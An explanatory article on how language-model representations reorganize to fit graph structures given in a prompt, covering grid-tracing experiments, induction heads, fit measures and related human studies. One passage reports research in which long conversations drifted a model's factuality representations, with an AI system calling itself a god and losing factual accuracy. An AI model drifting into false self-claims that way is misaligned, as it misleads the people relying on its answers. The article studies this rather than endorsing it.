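# How language-model representations reorganize to fit new structures given in context

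## Tokens, activations and what a context can change

A large language model is a neural network that learns from a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. As it processes a prompt, it computes a long list of numbers for every word. These lists are the model's internal representations of the words. Some lie close together and others far apart, and much of this geometry reflects how people use the words in the training text. Since about 2025, researchers have studied cases in which the geometry shifts, within a single prompt, towards a structure found only in that prompt.

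In *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) placed common words with no obvious connection, such as apple, bird and sand, at random on a square grid. They took a random walk across the grid, moving one step horizontally or vertically at a time, and gave the resulting sequence of words to Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model from Meta. The sequence makes no sense as English and contains no mention of a grid. But after enough of it, the model's average representations of the words, plotted in two dimensions, formed the same grid, with apple next to its randomly assigned neighbors.

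It is unclear how to describe this change. Perhaps the model gained a new idea during the prompt, a small map on which apple sits beside bird. Decision theorists use the term "awareness growth" for a change in which possibilities an agent can consider at all. Or the model may already have had the idea of a grid, since its training text must be full of tables, street plans and board games, and the prompt only selected it. Bayesian accounts of in-context learning tend to favour this second explanation. It may also be that simple copying inside the network produces the picture as a side effect, in which case it is premature to talk of ideas. Judging between these explanations requires knowing a little about the parts of the network and which of them a prompt can alter.

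### From token to prediction

Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives the odd example of "Ralph", which is one token with a space in front of it and two, "R" and "alph", without. Park and colleagues chose words that are single tokens, so "word" and "token" mean the same thing in their experiments. The model is trained on next-token prediction, which means giving every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next, based on the text so far.

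Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, explain the architecture by following one token through it. The model first looks up the token's embedding, a vector that is the same wherever the token occurs. The vector then passes through a stack of layers (32 in Llama-3.1-8B). Each layer has a set of attention heads, which fetch information from other positions in the text, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which processes only the token's own vector. Both add their output to the vector. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into a score, called a logit, for each possible next token, and then converts the logits into probabilities that sum to one.

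Elhage and colleagues call the running total the residual stream. At any layer, it is the embedding plus everything that earlier layers have added, and whatever a layer adds stays there unless a later one cancels it. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones, so it has room for many kinds of information at once. A representation of a token is the state of this stream at one layer and one position. If apple occurs eighty times in a prompt, the model computes eighty representations of apple at every layer, and any of them may hold information about both fruit and apple's place on a grid.

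Attention heads matter most for what follows, because they alone carry information from one position to another. At each position a head computes three vectors from the residual stream: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at the current position *i* with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, and turns the results into attention weights Aᵢⱼ that sum to one. It then takes the weighted sum of the values,

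rᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ vⱼ,

and adds a transformed version of rᵢ to the stream at position *i*. Elhage and colleagues point out that the choice of source positions (the weights A) and the choice of what to copy from them (the values v) are separate operations. It also follows that whatever apple's representation reflects of the words around it must have come in through attention heads. The embedding contains nothing about the prompt, and the MLPs never see another position.

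A model's weights are the numbers that determine how each attention head forms its queries, keys and values, and what each MLP does with its input. Training sets the weights, and reading a prompt doesn't change them. Activations are the numbers the network computes as it processes the text. They include the residual stream and also the attention weights Aᵢⱼ, which depend on the text despite their name. A prompt can therefore change how information flows through the network without changing the weights. This effect lasts only as long as the prompt is in the context, so no trace of the grid remains when the same model starts with an empty context.

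Improvement of this kind, in which a model gets better at something through its prompt alone, is usually called in-context learning. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) distinguish two uses of the term in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. In the more popular one, "few-shot learning", the prompt contains some worked examples of a task, such as English words with their French translations, and the model has to continue with a new case. In the broader one, a model learns in context whenever its loss (the penalty for giving the actual next token a low probability) falls as the text goes on. Olsson and colleagues measured the broader kind as the loss at the 500th token minus the loss at the 50th, averaged over many texts. A model reading a walk over a grid learns in the broader sense, because the sequence becomes easier to predict the longer it runs, even though the prompt states no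 task and has no questions with answers.

### Why a moving representation is no surprise

The representation of a word always depends on its context. Beckmann and Queloz give the example of "bank". Its embedding might suggest a financial institution, but when "water", "mud" and "fish" appear nearby, attention heads bring information from those words into the residual stream at "bank", and the vector there comes to represent a riverbank. This is routine, and a model that couldn't do it would predict text about rivers poorly.

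*How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) measured how much a word's vectors differ between contexts in three early models, ELMo, BERT and GPT-2. It used cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. Representations of the same word in different sentences were less similar in the upper layers than in the lower ones. In GPT-2's last layer, all vectors point in nearly the same direction, even those of unrelated words. After correcting for this, representations of the same word in that layer were nearly as different as the measure allows. On average, a single fixed vector per word could account for less than 5 per cent of the variance in that word's representations.

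The words whose representations varied most across contexts included "the", "of" and "to", which hardly have separate senses to choose between. Ethayarajh concluded that the models do not assign each occurrence of a word to one of a finite list of stored senses. These models were small by present standards, and variation in "the" is very different from a map of a grid, but the result counts against the simplest view, that a context only selects from what the model has already stored.

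We would therefore expect apple's representation to change over a long walk on a grid, but what it changed into is surprising. Training prepares a model to adjust its representation of "bank" to context, since people have written a great deal about rivers and their banks. But nothing in the training text favours apple lying between bird and sand over any other arrangement, because Park and colleagues drew the layout at random. The fit also involves all the words at once. Any one vector may change for many reasons, but a grid appears only if the distances between all the words fit it together.

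### A ring of four words

A graph is a set of points, called nodes, and a set of edges, each of which joins two nodes. Two nodes are neighbours if an edge joins them. A square grid is a graph, but a smaller example is enough for most purposes. Four nodes A, B, C and D form a ring if the edges are A–B, B–C, C–D and D–A. The neighbours of A are then B and D, but not C, which is opposite A.

A random walk starts at some node and at each step moves to one of the current node's neighbours, all with equal probability. On the ring, that means a coin toss at every step. One possible walk is

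A B C B A D C D A.

With apple at A, bird at B, sand at C and math at D, the model receives "apple bird sand bird apple math sand math apple". This walk contains each of the eight ordered pairs that the ring permits (A then B, B then A, and so on) exactly once. No walk on this ring can have apple directly followed by sand.

The best prediction after apple gives bird and math a probability of one half each. The same prediction is best after sand, because opposite nodes on a four-node ring have the same two neighbours. Two steps after apple, the walk is at apple or sand with equal probability. A four-by-four grid of words is less symmetrical. Its corner words have two neighbours and its four inner words have four, so a long walk visits an inner word twice as often as a corner word.

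### Recalling what came next

The standard explanation of how a network with fixed weights might predict such a walk starts from a mechanism that Elhage and colleagues found in very small transformers with two layers of attention and no MLPs. The mechanism needs two attention heads in different layers. Suppose the prompt contains "apple bird", then other words, then "apple" again.

At the position of bird, a previous-token head attends one place back, to apple. *Birth of a Transformer* (2023) describes this head as attending by position and copying whatever word it finds. The residual stream at bird then contains information about both apple and bird. When apple appears again, a head in a later layer, the induction head, forms a query from it. That query matches the key at the earlier bird, because the induction head computes its keys from the information that the previous-token head copied.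 The induction head therefore attends to bird and copies it, which raises the logit of bird as the next token. Both heads and both layers are necessary because bird and the second apple initially have no information in common for a single head to match on, as *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) notes. Some writers call the whole mechanism an induction head, but "induction circuit" is the clearer name for the pair.

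The circuit follows a rule that works for any two tokens, with no stored table of which words go together. Olsson and colleagues used this property to find induction heads in larger models. They gave the models a repeated sequence of random tokens, where knowledge of English doesn't help. They counted a head as an induction head if it attended to the token that had followed the current token's earlier occurrence and also raised that token's logit.

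Olsson and colleagues also proposed the much bolder hypothesis that induction heads, together with looser versions that match similar rather than identical tokens, account for most in-context learning in models of every size. They tracked 34 transformers through training and ran more than 50,000 ablations, switching off components to see what depended on them. Induction heads appeared early in training, just as in-context learning abruptly improved, and changes to the architecture that shifted the timing of one also shifted the other. In small models, switching the heads off greatly reduced in-context learning. They acknowledged that the evidence for large models was mainly correlational.

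Later work supports the induction-head mechanism more than the bold claim about it. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) reports experiments on Llama-3-8B, a close relative of the model in the grid experiment. Preventing 1 per cent of its induction heads from attending in the induction pattern harmed pattern completion about as much as removing those heads altogether. However, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared 12 models in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* and found that few-shot learning depends mainly on a different type, function-vector heads, whose output encodes the task as a whole. The dependence was strongest in the larger models. Many of these heads had begun as induction heads earlier in training.

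The modest version is enough to predict the next word in a random walk. By the end of the nine-word walk above, apple has been followed once by bird and once by math, so a circuit that recalls both pairs already has the two correct continuations. Good predictions on a walk are therefore, by themselves, weak evidence that a model represents the ring.

### Looking at vectors

Principal component analysis (PCA) can show sixteen points from a space of several thousand dimensions in a flat plot. It finds the direction along which the points are most spread out, then the direction of greatest spread at right angles to the first, and so on. The plot places each point by its position along the first two directions. If the average vectors for A, B, C and D lie at the corners of a square, in that order, the plot shows the ring. It leaves out whatever lies along the remaining directions, and the model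 may not use the directions with the most spread. Park and colleagues acknowledge that PCA plots have known pitfalls, and they backed theirs with a numerical measure of fit.

A linear probe tests whether vectors contain the answer to a yes-or-no question, such as whether the previous word was "apple". The researcher collects vectors for which the answer is known and trains the probe on them. The probe described in *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts* (2024) multiplies each number in a vector by a learned coefficient, adds up the products and converts the sum into a probability. If such a simple probe gets the answer right on vectors outside its training set, the vectors must already contain the information in an accessible form.

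Testing whether the model itself uses that information requires an intervention. Beckmann and Queloz describe one by researchers at Anthropic, who had found a direction in Claude 3 Sonnet's activations that responded to mentions and images of the Golden Gate Bridge. That finding was a correlation, much like a probe's result. When the researchers then forced the activation along that direction to ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, it replied that it was the Golden Gate Bridge.

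## The graph-tracing experiments

Park and colleagues first circulated the grid experiment in December 2024 and presented it at the ICLR conference in 2025. They start with the example of a prompt that announces a new product called Strawberry. A model that knows strawberry only as a fruit should treat the word as a product name for the rest of that prompt. The graph experiments simplify this case by using prompts that contain only familiar words with new relations to one another. In the task, called graph tracing, the model reads a sequence generated by a hidden graph and has to predict a node that could validly come next.

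### Walks, pairs and averages

The experiments used three graphs. The first was a four-by-four grid of words: apple, bird, car, egg, house, milk, plane, opera, box, sand, sun, mango, rock, math, code and phone. The second was a ring of ten nodes, and the third was a hexagonal lattice, like a honeycomb, with thirty nodes.

For the grid, the prompt was a random walk, as described above. For the ring, Park and colleagues drew pairs of neighbours at random and listed them in sequence, such as apple and banana, then orange and onion, then fig and carrot. Consecutive pairs need not be related, so the list doesn't follow a path around the ring. To represent the whole ring, a model has to piece it together from overlapping pairs.

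They then took the vectors for the most recent 50 tokens at a given layer and computed one mean vector per word. In fifty steps on the grid, a corner word appears about twice and an inner word about four times, and a word may easily be missing. So they ran one prompt starting at each node of the graph and pooled the results. The points in their plots are these mean token representations, projected onto the first two principal components. The researchers compute the average for apple from vectors that may differ a good deal from one another, and no single position in the network holds it.

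### What appears as the prompt grows

The published plots for the grid show layer 26 of Llama-3.1-8B at contexts of 200, 400 and 1,400 words. As the context grows, the sixteen points move into the arrangement of the hidden grid. By 1,400 words, the walk has crossed each of the grid's 24 edges nearly sixty times on average, so the model has plenty of evidence about which words are neighbours.

The layer matters as much as the length of the prompt. For the ring, Park and colleagues plotted layers 1, 6, 16 and 26 after 100 and after 400 words of context. At layer 6, apple and orange lie fairly close together, as both are fruits. By layer 26 they are on nearly opposite sides, which matches the hidden ring, where they are four steps apart out of a maximum of five. This separation is clearer with the longer context. The early layers thus reflect what the model learned about the words in training,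 while the later ones reflect the prompt.

The ten words on this ring are all fruits or vegetables, while the grid's words have little in common, so the ring is a slightly different test. The model has already learned to associate some of the ring's words with each other, but the ring arranges them without regard to meaning, and in the later layers the plot no longer shows those associations.

The grid comes out distorted, wide in the middle and cramped around the edge. Park and colleagues attribute this to how often the walk visits each word, since the four inner words come up twice as often as the corners. The visits are uneven because the walk has to turn back at the edge. If opposite edges were joined, every word would have four neighbours and the visits would even out. The representations therefore reflect frequency as well as structure. This is a clue to how the grid arises, because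 if the model had simply inferred that the words form a four-by-four grid, there would be no obvious reason for the middle to be larger.

Llama's predictions improve too. Park and colleagues measured rule-following accuracy, the total probability that the model gives to neighbours of the current word. If part of the graph runs apple, car, bird and the walk has reached car, they add the probabilities of apple and bird. A model that spread its probability evenly over the sixteen words of the grid would score about 0.2. Plotted against the logarithm of context length, Llama's score climbs slowly at first and then bends sharply upwards, at about the 26th example on the sixteen-word grid. The bend comes shortly after the representations of neighbouring words are closest together, as measured by Dirichlet energy. Park and colleagues argue that simple copying from the prompt would produce a curve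 of a different shape.

This accuracy measure is lenient. A model can score perfectly by putting all its probability on a single valid neighbour, even though a random walk is equally likely to move to any valid neighbour. A high score shows that the model avoids invalid steps, but not how well it has learned the graph.

### Other models, and structure that fades

Park and colleagues repeated the experiments on four more models: Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and Google's Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. They report similar results in all four, but the structure isn't always in the same place. They could show the grid and the hexagonal lattice in each model's last layer, but for the ring they chose a different layer in every model, from layer 10 to layer 20. In Llama-3.2-1B, the ring appeared in the second and third principal components instead of the first two. Researchers are more likely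 to find a ring if they can choose which layers and components to look at, which is one reason other people should test the result with a fixed procedure.

Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, tested three sizes of Gemma 3 (4, 12 and 27 billion parameters) and OLMo 2 13B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. They used four-by-four and five-by-five grids and straight lines of 16 and 25 words, with many random assignments of words to nodes. Besides Dirichlet energy, they measured how well the distances between mean vectors tracked the distances between words on the graph. In general, the main result held up, and the representations matched the graph better as the context grew.

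But OLMo 2 and Gemma 3 4B were exceptions. OLMo 2, reading pairs from the 16-word line, formed the structure quickly and then lost it much later in the same prompt. Gemma 3 4B's results were erratic on the five-by-five grid, where one measure of fit improved with context but the other changed less regularly. For each model and graph, Lepori and colleagues also looked for the context length that gave the best fit, and these lengths ranged from 100 to 1,600 words. OLMo 2's best length for the 16-word line was 150 when the words were in the model's own partly written reply and 1,400 when they were in the user's message. The words and the graph were of the same kind in both cases, so such a large difference suggests that the best length is either very sensitive to formatting or not very well defined.

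The decay is hard to explain if the model infers the graph and then retains it. Every additional pair is further evidence for the same line of words, so a learner that had identified the line after 150 words would have no reason to abandon it after a thousand. The decay would be less surprising if the geometry were a by-product of some process that depends on what is in the context and how the model attends to it. It also means that the steadily clearer structure in Park and colleagues' plots is typical but not universal.

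### Moving a word to another place

Park and colleagues also ran a preliminary test of whether the vectors' positions affect the model's predictions. Suppose the walk has just reached apple. They took the vector for apple and changed only its coordinates along the first two principal components, replacing them with the average coordinates of a target word, such as opera. Then they let the model finish its computation and checked whether its top prediction was a neighbour of opera. They did this in 1,000 random contexts, using every other word on the graph as the target in turn. The table gives the share of cases in which the top prediction was a neighbour of the target.

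| Change to the last word's vector | Ring | Grid | Hexagonal lattice |
|---|---|---|---|
| First two components set to the target's | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.30 |
| First three components set to the target's | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.42 |
| No change | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.07 |
| Random vector | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.06 |

This is a large effect for a change to two or three directions in a space of several thousand dimensions, and it shows that the leading components affect the model's predictions. Park and colleagues call the method rudimentary and conclude that the components play some causal role but don't fully explain the predictions.

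Each word has its own spot in the plot, so the two coordinates could play that role as a position on a map or equally as a label that identifies the word to later layers. If opera's coordinates lead later layers to treat the current word as opera, an induction circuit can retrieve what followed opera earlier in the prompt. The model would then predict opera's neighbours even if it made no use of how close together they lie.

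### Shuffling the days of the week

The paper's most informative experiment uses words that already have a strong structure, the days of the week. Engels and colleagues had found that language models represent the days in a circle, in calendar order. Park and colleagues shuffled them onto a new seven-node ring that linked days that are not adjacent in the calendar, and gave Llama-3.1-8B random pairs of neighbours from it. In such a prompt, Monday might appear repeatedly beside Thursday and never beside Tuesday, which conflicts with the order the model learned in training.

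At layer 21, the first two principal components still show the days in a circle in their usual order, and lines drawn between the new neighbours form a star across it. In the third and fourth components, the same seven points form the new ring. The model has kept the old arrangement and added the new one in different directions.

A little geometry shows how both can fit into one vector. Principal components are at right angles to each other. Write *c* for a day's position in the plane of the first two components and *n* for its position in the plane of the third and fourth. For any two days *d* and *e*, the squared distance between their mean vectors is then

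‖h_d − h_e‖² = ‖c_d − c_e‖² + ‖n_d − n_e‖² + (the contribution of the remaining directions).

Monday and Tuesday can stay close in the first term while they move far apart in the second. Both arrangements can coexist because a later layer can use either plane without the other. Park and colleagues found that new neighbours moved closer together in the third and fourth components as the context grew. We would expect the change to appear there if the calendar plane did not change.

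The model's predictions, by contrast, come to follow the new ring. At first the model continues a day with one of its calendar neighbours. This tendency weakens very quickly once the pairs keep violating it, and what remains fades slowly over several hundred examples. The calendar still accounts for more of the spread among the vectors after the predictions have switched, so the size of a structure in a PCA plot is evidently a poor guide to which information the model uses.

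### Replacing an old meaning or adding a new one

In the weekday experiment, the prompt "overrides" what the model has learned only in the sense that the model stops using the calendar order to make predictions. Its representations still contain that order. *Structured In-Context Task Representations* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2024), a short workshop version of the work, likewise describes the override as the construction of a new representation in dimensions that the prior doesn't use.

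The grid and the fruit ring look more like replacement, because the new structure takes over the first two components and the old relations are no longer visible. I doubt that they are really a different case. Sixteen unrelated words differ in many ways that follow no single pattern, so their differences are probably spread thinly over many directions. A new pattern that involves all the words can then become the strongest without displacing anything. The days of the week already have a strong pattern of their own, so the new one appears in the third and fourth components. If this is right, apple still carries its fruit-related information at layer 26, but outside the two directions in the plot. The plots can't confirm this because they show only those two directions. A probe for the old meaning at layer 26 would be a better test.

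The architecture also makes it natural for the model to add the graph structure to a word's existing meaning rather than replace that meaning. Each layer adds to the residual stream, and graph tracing doesn't obviously require a later layer to cancel the information that apples are fruit.

Some evidence from outside graph tracing appears to point the other way. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, trained a probe on the activations of Gemma 3 27B to separate factual from non-factual answers to yes-or-no questions. They then replayed long conversations to the model and applied the probe again. Before one conversation, in which an AI system discusses its own consciousness, the probe classified a denial that the model has subjective experiences as factual. Afterwards, it classified the denial as non-factual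 and the claim to have experiences as factual. The classification of answers to general science questions mostly did not change.

The model's answers changed too. In another conversation, the AI system talks at length about chakras and eventually describes itself as a god. The model's accuracy on questions about chakras fell from 78 per cent to zero, while its accuracy on general factual questions fell only from 99 to 95 per cent. Lampinen and colleagues note that such changes can appear faster than the grid, and from far more natural text.

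Here the old and new values are opposite positions along the same direction, so one replaces the other, but the replacement is easily undone. When Lampinen and colleagues scripted an argument between two copies of a model, one claiming to be conscious and the other denying it, the representations flipped depending on whose turn it was. A story about a conscious language model, clearly presented as science fiction, had much less effect than a conversation in which the model appeared to have made the claims itself. The researchers interpret this as the model playing a role rather than changing its beliefs. They tested only a few conversations and did not establish that the representations they probed cause the model's answers.

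The experiments suggest that the model adds a new arrangement of the weekdays to the old one, whereas in the conversations it switches reversibly between representations. I know of nothing in them that shows a prompt erasing an old meaning, and with fixed weights it is hard to see how such a loss could outlast the prompt. The weekday result matters most for the larger question, because a model that only switched between stored arrangements wouldn't need to represent both at once. It doesn't settle the question, though, since the new ring might be an arrangement that the model already had and only filled in with weekdays.

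### People who saw similar sequences

Park and colleagues point out that a version of their task with pictures instead of words has given very similar results in people. Garvert, Dolan and Behrens (2017), in *A map of abstract relational knowledge in the human hippocampal–entorhinal cortex*, showed 23 people sequences of pictured objects, each generated by a random walk on a graph. The participants' task was to learn which button went with which orientation of an object, and when questioned later, none reported noticing any structure in the sequences.

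The next day they lay in a brain scanner and saw seven of the objects in random order. The analysis relied on fMRI adaptation, in which a brain region tends to respond less to a stimulus just after responding to one it represents similarly. In the entorhinal cortex, a region involved in memory and navigation, the response to an object was weaker when the previous object was closer to it on the hidden graph. The number of links between two objects predicted the signal, but the average time between them during training did not. When Garvert and colleagues used the signals as distances to place the objects on a plane, the layout resembled the graph (a correlation of 0.65 with the true link distances). Fewer than 1 per cent of graphs with randomly reassigned links matched the layout as well.

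The human result closely resembles the grid of words, but the experiments differ in two ways. First, the participants were tested a day later, so their brains must have stored something, whereas a model keeps nothing once the prompt is gone. In this respect, the human result is closer to what training does to a model's weights. Second, the objects in the scanner came in random order. In the language-model experiment, the researchers take the vectors from the walk itself, where the word before apple is always one of apple's neighbours, so any information that apple's vector picks up from the preceding word is about a neighbour. Garvert and colleagues' design removes this complication on the day of the scan.

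They also found that a weighted sum of future states fit the brain signal better than ordinary straight-line distances did. This sum is similar to what reinforcement-learning researchers call a successor representation. It describes each object by how often every other object is likely to follow it over the next several steps, with later steps counting for less. On the four-word ring, bird and math would weigh heavily in the description of apple, and sand, which is two steps away, would weigh less. An agent can learn such a description from transitions alone, so something that looks like a map may come from predicting what follows what, in people as well as in models.

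A follow-up from the same group is relevant to whether a new structure replaces the old one or is added to it. In *An abstract relational map emerges in the human medial prefrontal cortex with consolidation*, Baram, Nili and colleagues (2026) taught 23 people two graphs over the same 17 objects, with the background colour showing which graph applied. Scans of the medial temporal lobe, which includes the entorhinal cortex, showed traces of both graphs. The irrelevant graph also slightly influenced people's choices, about a tenth as strongly as the relevant one. This is rather like a model that has switched to the new ring of weekdays and still represents the calendar. The brain data are less clear-cut than the weekday plots, however. The second scanning session showed no sign of the relevant graph in that region, and a second method of analysis gave weaker support once the researchers excluded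 comparisons that visual similarity could explain.

### Is a place on the grid a meaning?

Park and colleagues describe their results as a change in what words mean to the model, and they appeal to a philosophical theory called conceptual role semantics to justify this. *Semantics, Conceptual Role* (Block, 1997) traces the contemporary form of the theory to the philosopher Gilbert Harman. On this theory, a symbol's meaning is its role in perception, thought and decision-making, which includes both what the symbol does and what it would do in other circumstances. The theory suits language models because it can apply to symbols inside a computer as well as thoughts in a brain. It implies that when the role of "apple" in a prompt changes, its meaning there changes too.

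According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conceptual Role Semantics* entry, all versions of the theory locate an expression's meaning in its use, not in what it is made of or what accompanies it. A vector's position in a plot is closer to what the symbol is made of, and the fact that apple often appears next to bird concerns what accompanies it. Only the predictions and the intervention on the principal components are evidence about use. By the theory's standard, the famous picture of the grid is therefore the weakest part of the case for a new meaning.

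There is some reason to think that predicting neighbours is enough of a use. Within the prompt, the only role of "apple" is to permit some next words and exclude others, and the model's predictions come to fit those limits. The intervention also reveals part of the counterfactual role that Block asks for, since it shows what the model would predict if the last word's vector had been different.

But this role is very thin. A table of which words have followed which would support the same predictions, and few people would say that the table gives apple a new meaning. In the strawberry example, someone who learns about the new product can conclude that a company makes it, that it has a price and that it is inedible. A walk on a grid supports no such conclusions about apple. Harman also insists, in a passage reprinted in *Excerpts of articles on conceptual role semantics*, that conceptual role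 is not wholly internal, and it is unclear what apple's place on a random grid could relate to outside the prompt.

Ciecierski and Grabarczyk repeat a well-known objection to the theory, that if a word's meaning depends on all the inferences its user would make with it, hardly any two people mean the same thing by it. In the weekday case, any new link would then change what "Monday" means, so adding a meaning would be no different from replacing one. A defender could reply that only some inferences matter to meaning, but would then have to say whether "Thursday may come next" is one of them.

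A richer role would include inferences beyond the next step. A model that had given "apple" a new meaning should be able to work out which word lies two places below it on the grid, or apply a rule about positions to a word it hasn't yet seen used that way. Lepori and colleagues tested open-weight models on tasks like these, and the models mostly did poorly.

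## What it means for representations to fit a graph

So far, "the vectors form a grid" has meant that someone saw a grid in a plot. Comparing models, layers and context lengths requires a numerical measure of fit, and researchers have used several. These measures can give conflicting results even for four words on a ring.

### Dirichlet energy

Park and colleagues use Dirichlet energy, which adds up the squared distances between neighbouring words. Let hᵢ be the mean vector of word *i* at some layer, and let Nᵢⱼ be 1 if an edge joins words *i* and *j* and 0 if not. Then

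E = Σᵢⱼ Nᵢⱼ ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖².

Each edge appears twice in this sum, once in each direction. The calculations below count it once, which makes no difference to the ratios.

If the four words of the ring sit at the corners of a square, with A at (1, 0), B at (0, 1), C at (−1, 0) and D at (0, −1), the squared distance is 2 between neighbours and 4 between opposite words. The energy of the four edges is the sum of their squared distances, 8, and the total for all six pairs is 16, so the edges' share is 0.5. If the words stay in place but the edges are instead A–C, C–B, B–D and D–A, two edges cross the square diagonally, so the energy rises to 12 and the share to 0.75. If all four words were equally far apart, the share would be 4/6, or 0.667, for any ring. A share below 0.667 means that neighbours are closer together than the average pair.

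On the four-by-four grid, 24 of the 120 pairs of words are joined by edges. If the words' representations were all equally far apart, these pairs would account for 0.2 of the total squared distance between all pairs. If the representations formed a perfectly regular flat grid, the share would be 0.0375.

The share is more informative than the raw energy because the energy can fall without the vectors fitting the graph any better. If all the words collapse to the same vector, the energy is zero, but the vectors contain nothing about the graph. Halving the sides of the square also cuts the energy, from 8 to 2, without changing its shape. Park and colleagues argue that full collapse can't explain their results, since the plots show distinct points and the model predicts well. As a further check, they standardized the vectors by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation,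 so that shrinking has no effect and collapsed vectors have no finite score. The curves looked much the same but were noisier, especially for the ring. Lepori and colleagues instead divide the energy by the total squared distance over all pairs, which gives the share calculated above.

Even the lowest possible share does not guarantee that the vectors distinguish every node. If A and B sit at one point and C and D at another, two edges have length zero and the share is 0.5, the same as for the square and the lowest that any layout of the ring can reach.

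### Distance correlation and probes

Lepori and colleagues' second measure, distance correlation, detects this problem. It is the correlation, across all pairs of words, between the straight-line distance separating their mean vectors and the number of steps between them on the graph. The square scores 1 and the two-point layout only 0.5. A perfect flat four-by-four grid scores about 0.96, because the straight line between two words can be shorter than the path along the edges.

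Distance correlation is less sensitive than Dirichlet energy to mistakes about neighbours. Suppose sixteen words belong on a line in the order 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on, but each pair is swapped, so their vectors lie in the order 2, 1, 4, 3. Seven of the fifteen edges then join words whose vectors are three places apart. The correlation is still 0.93, because the many long distances hardly change, but the energy is almost five times that of the correct order. The energy is more relevant to next-word prediction, but judging whether the model has a map of the graph calls for both measures.

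Another approach is to train a probe to recover the edges. Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026), in *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, did this with Alibaba's Qwen3 models, which read walks of 48 to 80 fruit names. The probe is a matrix W that projects each word's mean vector to a point z = Wᵀh, usually in two dimensions. It gives the probability that words *u* and *v* are neighbours as

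p = σ(β − ‖z_u − z_v‖²),

where σ is the function that converts any number into a probability and β is a learned offset. The closer two points are, the more likely the probe is to classify them as neighbours.

Matsutani and colleagues score the probe by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the chance that the probe gives a randomly chosen pair of neighbours a higher probability than a randomly chosen pair of non-neighbours, with ties counting half. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The table compares the measures on the true ring, A–B–C–D. Its last column ranks pairs by raw distance, without a trained projection.

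| Layout of the four words | Energy share | Distance correlation | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square, in the order A, B, C, D | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Square, in the order A, C, B, D | 0.75 | −0.50 | 0.25 |
| All equally far apart | 0.67 | undefined | 0.50 |
| A with B, and C with D | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 |

Training the projection makes the probe more sensitive but also more likely to find structure that isn't there. Four equidistant vectors are the corners of a tetrahedron, and a linear projection can flatten a tetrahedron into a square with the corners in any order. A probe trained on only one set of vectors could therefore find any ring in them. Matsutani and colleagues trained their probe on 500 samples and tested it on different ones. When they replaced the activations with random numbers, it scored about 0.5, as expected.

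A score well above 0.5 requires only that neighbours' vectors resemble each other more than other pairs' do, whatever the reason, so it doesn't show that the model has coordinates for the words. It also doesn't show that the model uses the structure, because with extra demonstrations in the prompt, the Qwen3 models became much better at a task on the graph while the probe's score and the energy share barely changed.

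### Why a PCA plot can draw the graph

PCA uses only the vectors, not the graph's edges, yet its first two components look like the graph. Park and colleagues explain this with spectral embedding.

Consider layouts that give each word a single number, with the squares of the numbers adding up to one. The layout with the lowest energy, z⁽¹⁾, gives every word the same number. The next, z⁽²⁾, has the lowest energy of all layouts at right angles to z⁽¹⁾, which means that its numbers sum to zero. Then z⁽³⁾ has the lowest energy at right angles to both, and so on. For A, B, C and D on the ring, we can take

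z⁽²⁾ = (1, 0, −1, 0)/√2 and z⁽³⁾ = (0, 1, 0, −1)/√2.

With these as horizontal and vertical coordinates, A is on the right, B at the top, C on the left and D at the bottom. This is the square again, now as the ring's spectral embedding. The remaining layout, (1, −1, 1, −1)/2, gives neighbours opposite signs and has the highest energy.

Park and colleagues prove that the first two principal components are z⁽²⁾ and z⁽³⁾ if the vectors have the lowest possible energy subject to one condition. The condition is that the vectors keep a certain minimum size in each of several perpendicular directions, with a different minimum for each. The proof breaks the vectors down into perpendicular patterns over the words, u₁, u₂ and so on, with sizes σ₁, σ₂ and so on. The energy is then

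E = Σₖ σₖ² E(uₖ).

Minimizing this requires every size to be at its minimum and the largest to be paired with the lowest-energy pattern, z⁽¹⁾. PCA removes z⁽¹⁾ when it subtracts the mean, so the plot starts with z⁽²⁾.

Without the minimum sizes, the lowest-energy solution is again a single point. The theorem does not establish what in a language model would keep the words apart.

The prediction about the components fits the data fairly well. Park and colleagues measured the cosine similarity, ignoring its sign, between each of the first two components and the matching layout. It was about 0.95 for both components on the grid, 0.94 and 0.93 on the ring, and about 0.75 for both on the hexagonal lattice. Two random patterns over sixteen words would typically have a similarity of about 0.2.

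Spectral embedding may also explain the distorted grid. Along each side of a four-by-four grid, the spectral coordinates are proportional to 0.92, 0.38, −0.38 and −0.92, so the middle gap is about 1.4 times as wide as the outer ones. Llama's grid is stretched in the same way. Visit frequency may contribute too, but a low-energy layout would have this kind of distortion even if the walk visited every word equally often. The distortion alone is therefore poor evidence that the representations reflect frequency.

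### Does the model minimize energy?

Park and colleagues hypothesize that the model internally runs an energy-minimization process to find the right structure. They relate this to earlier work on toy tasks, such as linear regression, in which in-context learning seemed to be a hidden optimization. Their formal hypothesis is much weaker, stating only that the energy of the mean vectors at a given layer falls as the context grows.

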